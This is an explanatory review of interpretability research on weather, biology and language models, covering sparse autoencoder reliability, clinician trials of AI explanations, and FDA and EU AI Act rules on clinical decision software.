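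Gu and Last (2026) found in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* that GraphCast also depends on a feature with no apparent physical meaning, which is active at fixed points of the model's internal grid whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error of two-day forecasts of a standard pressure-related measure by 19%, while removing another feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. Someone who inspected only the physically meaningful features would miss part of what the forecast relies on. However, every forecast uses the same grid, so this feature is unlike a hospital's mark on an X-ray, which varies between hospitals.

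Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's known tendency to predict too little strengthening in storms that intensify fast. In seven such storms, returning a feature associated with convection (rising air) to its normal level reduced the predicted pressure drop by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa). Doing the same to a feature associated with rotating air near the surface reduced it by 3.0 hPa. Changing other features that were active about as often had almost no effect. Strengthening the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when they picked the best setting for each storm in hindsight. The table shows the results when they chose each storm's setting based on the other six storms.

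| Forecast | Median error in the storm's central pressure |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 hPa |
| Stronger convection feature | 7.4 hPa |
| Stronger rotation feature | 2.5 hPa |
| Adding the average error from the other storms | 2.3 hPa |

The convection feature made the forecasts worse, and the rotation feature did about as well as a simple statistical correction. The reference values also came from ERA5, which underestimates these storms' depth by more than 40 hPa. The experiment identifies features that affect predicted storm strength, but forecasters wouldn't need them to make more accurate predictions.

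### Predictions outside the training data

If a spacecraft orbiting the sun fires its engine, a model that fits one ellipse to the spacecraft's last 100 positions will mix points from before and after the burn, and its predictions will be wrong until the old points drop out. A model that computes the force needs only two positions from after the burn. Liu and colleagues expect models that represent force to have this kind of advantage, but they call this speculation. Their model could also fail at greater distances, because the simulated planets stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun, and a network that has learned the force over that range may not compute it correctly at a distance of 10.

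GraphCast's response to moderate steering is encouraging for storms like those in its training data. The runaway storm at the largest setting is a reason for caution about stronger ones, although the steering may have pushed the activations into a range that no real weather would produce. MacMillan and Ouellette cite work by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, who found that conventional physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models. A forecaster has good reason to keep running a physics-based model alongside an AI model, as the European weather centre ECMWF has done since it put its own AI model into operation in 2025.

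Biologists have no equivalent of the physics-based model to fall back on for cells. Labelling cell types in a new sample requires little beyond associations, so a laboratory can reasonably rely on Geneformer for this after checking a few hundred labels on its own samples. Predicting the effect of a new drug, or of switching off two genes that nobody has switched off together, depends on regulation, and thousands of matches between features and gene sets wouldn't make such a prediction more believable. A better check is to hold out the results of some real knockdowns, have the model predict them, and see whether its predictions are more accurate than using the average effect of all the other knockdowns.

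## Tests of the interpretability tools themselves

Kendiukhov looked for knowledge of gene regulation in Geneformer and found almost none. The model may lack that knowledge, or the sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have failed to extract it. Positive results are ambiguous too. A feature that seems to mark a disease may reflect something the model learned, or the SAE might have produced a similar feature from an untrained model reading the same text.

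*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates four questions: whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the structure it is meant to find, whether a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, whether the model uses the feature, and whether the feature helps with a task. A good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

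### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers. If a model had one correct list of features, two SAEs with different starting numbers should learn the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, by training two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order.

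They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions that score an activation and those that rebuild it. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B.

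Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its cosine similarity with the feature paired with it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE can therefore miss a concept that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the study used a different model, layer and dictionary size, and a looser matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that extra data helps less and less, and that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

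One reason SAE features can differ from run to run is that different directions can describe the same region. Suppose one SAE has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so no feature counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to lie in regions that reappear from run to run. A claim about such a region may be reproducible even if a claim about one feature in it isn't.

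Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. This is reassuring about average performance but less so about rare cases, because unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for a rare disease would also be active on few tokens.

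### Do features look meaningful when the model has learned nothing?

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on versions of those models whose weights were replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked words had activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version scored higher.

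The likely explanation is that text has structure before any model processes it. The word "insulin" enters a network with random weights as the same list of numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. The description "mentions of insulin" will be accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about insulin.

Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random models, where they mostly responded to only one or a few. A feature active on "insulin", "metformin" and descriptions of high blood sugar would therefore be better evidence of learning than one active on a single word.

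Training an interpretability tool several times and checking which features reappear can be a stronger test than scoring the features' descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, few features reappeared across runs, although their descriptions could still score well. Comparing features with outside records can also be a stronger test than description scores. This comparison clearly separated Simon and Zou's protein model from a copy with shuffled weights.

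Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They report that SAEs with restricted random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones on description accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. In the version that came closest overall, training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with the one training would otherwise produce, so the SAE could still learn a lot. With the directions completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But the frozen version still matched the trained one at detecting concepts with a single feature,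 and both scored 0.70 in one setting. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance.

### Do autoencoders beat a simple probe?

If SAEs isolate the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on their features should detect those concepts well, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations.

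They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that SAE probes wouldn't look better just because they had more attempts at the test. They chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

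One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with the test text in another language. The SAE probe's eight features included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they repeatedly saw promising results for SAEs disappear when they found a stronger ordinary method to compare against.

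Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

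The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being. Its researchers wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. But they expected SAEs to remain helpful for investigating puzzling model behaviour. They also acknowledged that harmful intent might be a poor test, since it may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

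Simple methods can also outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling the language in which a model replies, where a direction computed from averages of activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### What the rebuilt activation leaves out

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE rebuilds activations by the explained variance:

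EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the activation, x̂ the SAE's copy and x̄ the average activation. An SAE can explain most of the variance and still lose something important. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers. The first reflects a note's topic and has a variance of 99, and the second reflects whether the patient has sepsis and has a variance of 1. An SAE that rebuilds only the first explains 99% of the variance, but a probe on its copy can't detect sepsis at all.

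Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss by training probes on rebuilt activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the AUROC was 0.048 lower than with a probe trained on the original activations, which meant going from ordering almost every pair of harmful and harmless prompts correctly to getting about one in 20 wrong. On familiar prompts it was only 0.002 lower, so a test on those alone would have missed the larger drop.

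A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in these activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

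Researchers can test how the error affects the model itself by substituting the copy for the original activation and letting the model continue. Heap and colleagues divide the resulting rise in prediction loss by the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is normally 3.0, and becomes 3.2 with the copy and 8.0 with zeros, the result is 0.2/5 = 4%. Zeros are a very weak comparison because they destroy everything the model has computed at that layer, so a result of 4% doesn't show that the error is negligible.

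Reconstruction error can also distort steering experiments. If researchers change one feature and pass on the SAE's reconstruction, the output changes partly because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. CAST also preserved this part when it subtracted template features.

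Even a clean edit to a model's activations can mislead researchers about what information the model uses. The survey describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 or −1 depending on a diagnosis, the second is always 0, and later layers use only the second. Researchers take (1, 0) and replace its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). The output changes because the second number has changed, even though the model doesn't normally use the diagnosis.

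### Discovery, medical data and newer designs

Defenders of SAEs can reply that testing on known concepts favours probes, while SAEs are meant for finding unknown ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable list of features would help with discovery. By that standard, it isn't a serious failure that the Evo 2 prophage feature was less accurate than conventional tools.

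There is still little evidence that SAEs are better at discovery. Smith and colleagues found a feature for question marks that separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They might never have noticed this flaw in their data with an ordinary probe alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe. In the Alzheimer's study, researchers used an SAE to identify fragment length, which was already a known signal in cancer research. The earlier problems are also worse in discovery, because researchers have no labels to help them catch a feature that appears in only one run.

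Another reply is that SAEs would do better if trained on more relevant data. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe, but the AUROC lost through reconstruction on unfamiliar prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. This is indirect evidence that training on medical text would help a medical SAE, though perhaps only partly. Narrower training data isn't always better, since DNA from several species improved the recovery of human features in Evo 2.

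Newer designs fix some faults. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for four designs, each with about 60 active features per token. ReLU penalises total feature activity, TopK keeps a fixed number of features per token, HierarchicalTopK trains for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| | Explained variance | Features in at most 5% of other runs | Features in at least 95% of other runs |
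|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

ReLU, the oldest design, is the most stable but reconstructs activations least accurately. JumpReLU balances stability and reconstruction better than TopK, but TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and retrained briefly. The resulting SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well, but the method requires several training runs.

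Another fault is absorption, where a specific feature stops a general one from activating. A feature for infection might be inactive on notes about sepsis because a sepsis feature already covers them, so a doctor who searched by the infection feature would miss the patients with sepsis. Smith and colleagues say that a design called Matryoshka made substantial progress on absorption. Matryoshka was also one of the three designs that recovered less than 10% of the true features in the artificial data.

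### A protocol for a claim about one feature

Suppose a team studying a DNA model has 40 bacterial genes that switch on when iron is scarce and 40 that don't. The numbers in this example are invented. Before searching the model's 16,384 SAE features, the team writes down how it will choose one and sets aside several bacterial families. It then finds a feature that is active next to the iron genes, with an AUROC of 0.91. The team wants to claim that the model has learned an unrecorded DNA pattern that controls the response to iron.

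1. **Random-weight control.** The team gives a copy of the model random weights, trains an SAE on it and picks the best feature by the same rule. Even if all 16,384 features were unrelated to iron and to one another, the best would reach about 0.76 by chance with so few genes. A result of 0.77 for the random model would support the claim, and 0.90 would suggest that the feature reflects simple properties of the DNA sequence.
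2. **Repeated training.** It trains ten more SAEs with different starting numbers and looks for a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. Nine matches out of ten would be good evidence of stability. With only two, the team should drop the claim about a single feature and test whether a group of features marks the same genes.
3. **Simple baseline.** It trains a probe on the raw activations and a classifier on counts of short DNA sequences. It also runs a conventional search for patterns shared by the iron genes. If that search finds the same pattern, the discovery may be real, but it didn't require the model.
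4. **Intervention.** It lowers the feature in the original activations, keeping the reconstruction error, and checks whether the model's predictions change at the pattern more than elsewhere. Changing other features that are equally active should have less effect. This tests whether the model uses the feature. To test the biology, the team must alter the pattern in living bacteria and measure whether the genes still respond to low iron.
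5. **Held-out data.** It applies the unchanged feature and threshold once to the families it set aside. An AUROC of 0.85 would show that the pattern extends beyond the original bacteria. If the AUROC fell to 0.55, the team couldn't claim a general pattern, and it would need new data to test any revised version of the claim.

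## Explanations or outcome trials: what should justify clinical use?

A hospital that wants a model to advise its doctors needs grounds for expecting the advice to do more good than harm, but it doesn't have to determine what each feature in the model means. Researchers disagree about what those grounds should be, and laws in the United States and the European Union reflect parts of that disagreement.

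### Four answers

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors used aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium works in bipolar disorder. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments. London therefore wants regulators to ask whether a system has proved accurate and reliable at a specific task, and to limit its use to that task.

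Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They mainly criticise heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. A heat map can highlight a patch of lung without showing whether the model responded to an infection or to something else in the same place. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume the model responded to whatever she would have looked for herself. Ghassemi and colleagues would keep explanations as a tool for developers looking for faults, and rely on thorough validation to justify using a model on patients.

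The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, while developers replace models within months. The Kenyan trial was too small to show whether an AI tool prevented treatment failures, and a large enough trial might finish after the developer had withdrawn the model. London's own demand is easier to meet, because a hospital can measure accuracy much faster than patients' health.

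Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read instead of opaque models with added explanations. She reasons that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model could replace it. She says simple models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful measurements. In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula.

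Her argument is convincing for a risk score with 20 inputs. It helps less with clinical notes, scans and DNA, where a single word, pixel or base means little by itself. A hospital could use a complex model to extract facts from a note and a readable score to combine them, but the extraction could still be wrong.

Interpretability researchers hope to keep the complex model and check it by examining its internal workings. Gujral and colleagues at MIT, who studied protein models, suggest that knowing which features a model tracks could help researchers choose the right model for a task. Goodfire hopes to find out what a model relies on and to learn new biology in the process.

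In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) dispute an assumption the other three camps mostly share, that the doctor's problem is whether a prediction is right. Some uncertainty is of that kind, such as whether a patient's symptoms come from flu or an allergy. But they describe a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide how to interpret the symptoms, what to write in the record when the patient's safety may depend on it, and whether to ask directly. More data would not settle these questions, because reasonable professionals can interpret the same situation differently and their standards change over time.

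They suggest that software could point out the pattern of visits instead of showing a percentage, and could advise giving the patient more time to talk. Physicians, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when such a prompt should appear and how to word it, and would keep revising it.

The paper makes an argument without testing it experimentally, and it probably takes too narrow a view of what numbers can show. A clinic could count how often a prompt led to a disclosure or a false suspicion, and how often doctors ignored it. Doctors couldn't use those counts to decide what to write in the record, but the counts would show whether the prompt was doing any good.

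### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions?

Explanations work as a safety check only if clinicians who see them reject more of a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of heat maps.

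Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much that changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the data were compatible with no benefit. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped them read the maps. The study also tested only heat maps, the kind of explanation that Ghassemi and colleagues had already criticised.

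*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. Some saw the important region highlighted, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown highlighted regions were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown similar images. When the advice was wrong, the two groups were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

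An average would hide this pattern. If the assistant is right in 90% of cases, highlighting gives an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 23.6 = 85.9%, compared with 79.4% for similar images. Highlighting has the higher average whenever the assistant is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital might reasonably choose it for that reason, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard, because it doesn't help physicians catch errors.

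Explanations in words have not clearly done better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) gave dermatologists a melanoma classifier that named the suspicious characteristics of a mole and showed where they were. Compared with predictions alone, these explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but not their accuracy. A diagram of the claims for and against a language model's answer also didn't help people without medical jobs reject wrong answers.

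Readable models have a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspect the extra information distracted participants. Estimating apartment prices differs from diagnosing patients, and a doctor who used the same score every day might learn its weaknesses. Still, Rudin's argument for readable models better supports having experts inspect a model in advance than relying on a busy user to catch its errors.

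Nobody appears to have tested sparse autoencoder features this way, by giving clinicians some wrong predictions and counting how many they reject. Until someone does, the evidence that examining a model's internals protects patients has to come from what developers find before release.

### Good averages and harmed groups

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another model produced readable rules, and these showed its developers it had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

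The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A model that recommended sending these patients home would have deprived them of that treatment. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to tell.

The asthma pattern would have improved the network's score on more records from the same hospitals. A randomised trial could have exposed the harm, but only if it included enough asthma patients and researchers analysed their results separately. Suppose a trial divides 10,000 patients equally between care with and without a model, and 3% have a particular condition. The model lowers treatment failures from 5% to 4% in most patients but raises them from 5% to 15% in that 3%. Overall, failures fall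 from 5% to about 4.3%, so the trial looks like a success despite the harm to that group.

With 150 such patients in each arm, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting the harm if they named that group in advance. If they test 20 groups and correct for multiple comparisons, the chance drops to about 45%. This is probably the best argument for combining the two approaches. Researchers can inspect a model to identify which groups to watch, then use the trial to find out whether those groups come to harm.

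Researchers can sometimes find a model's flaws without inspecting how it works. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted future medical costs, and predicted these well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with measures of health in each group.

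Knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee fairness between groups either. Engineers understand how a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. But Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that when the device showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

### The US rule on independent review

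US law makes a doctor's ability to check a recommendation one of the conditions for leaving software unregulated. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The software must meet four criteria:

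1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

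The table applies the FDA's reading to some typical products.

| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds abnormalities in an X-ray | Device | Analyses an image |
| Interprets a patient's genetic variants | Device | Treats a DNA sequence as a pattern |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | Device | Leaves no time for review |
| Recommends treatment to a patient | Device | Has no professional user |
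| Lists guideline treatments for kidney failure | Not a device, if it shows its basis | Meets all four criteria |
| Estimates future heart risk from routine measurements | FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules | Gives one output, where only one is appropriate |

So a tool that analyzes images or DNA can't qualify for an exemption by explaining its output well. A hospital tool that scored patients' variants as EVEE does would be a device even if its written explanations were clear. A device can still reach the market, but its maker may first have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective.

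Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, fails the third criterion. In 2026, the FDA announced that it won't enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Heart-risk software would remain a device if it predicted events in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining when a decision counts as time-critical. The law firm also points out that the guidance covers only software for professionals, although many patients now consult chatbots.

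### Could a language model's rationale pass?

An FDA official answered this question, which had been submitted in advance, at a town hall in March 2026. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the official said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The official didn't say whether a written rationale is enough.

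The FDA's guidance suggests that a rationale alone is usually not enough. It recommends that developers also state the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and on what data, and report the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. A model's rationale could supply some of this patient-specific information, but it can't substitute for a missing clinical study. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not know enough about the training data to describe it.

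The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or whatever caused the model to produce it. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic for pneumonia, quotes the current guideline with its date, and lists the patient's allergy and kidney results. A doctor can check all of these and decide that the recommendation is sound, even if the model reached it in some other way. The FDA's examples fit the first meaning, since they describe software that matches a patient's details to the criteria in a named guideline.

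Suppose the model suggests a rare disease and produces a fluent argument for it from the symptoms, without citing any sources. The doctor can review the argument, but it may omit what determined the answer, such as a diagnosis in the referral letter. The FDA recommends that software identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation, so an argument that omits the decisive input doesn't meet this recommendation. Software that uses unverifiable information may also fail the second criterion. In the FDA's example, a tool that writes a diagnosis into a radiology report fails this criterion if the information can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources.

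A language model is therefore most likely to qualify when it mainly directs doctors to documents they can open, and least likely to qualify for difficult diagnoses, where doctors would most like help.

Doctors may not check the basis for a recommendation even when they can, and the fourth criterion concerns only what the software is intended to enable. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, or overreliance on automated suggestions, but discusses it mainly as a problem in urgent situations. Trained physicians in Pakistan accepted flawed recommendations on written cases that were not emergencies. The FDA says developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but at the town hall it had no specific recommendations about what those tests should show. One reasonable requirement would be to plant errors in some recommendations and measure how many of the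 flawed recommendations doctors reject with and without the rationale.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates complex models and requires their developers to make human oversight possible. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law, as well as uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Annex III also covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not law firms' research tools.

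The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending EU regulation adopted in July, delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations made compliance harder than expected. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

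| Article | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 | Developers design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
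| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | Developers ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Article 50 duties kept their original date. These duties help a patient know that she is talking to a chatbot, but they don't help her judge its answer.

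Article 13 requires much of the information that the FDA recommends, including performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. This information could help a hospital notice a problem like the pulse oximeter's. Article 14 goes further than the FDA's criterion by requiring the design to address automation bias, but only by enabling the people overseeing the system to stay aware of it. The experiments with heat maps suggest that information alone may not make them better at resisting the bias.

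The amendments also soften some duties. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. The European Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. This may spare manufacturers from documenting the same thing twice, but what hospitals receive in 2028 will depend on how the Commission uses this power.

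Article 86 of the Act gives people a limited right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might answer that the software put her in the second-most urgent group because of her pulse and temperature, and that a nurse agreed. It wouldn't have to explain what happened inside the model. Article 86 doesn't cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it gives no right to an explanation to a patient whose scan was misread by one.
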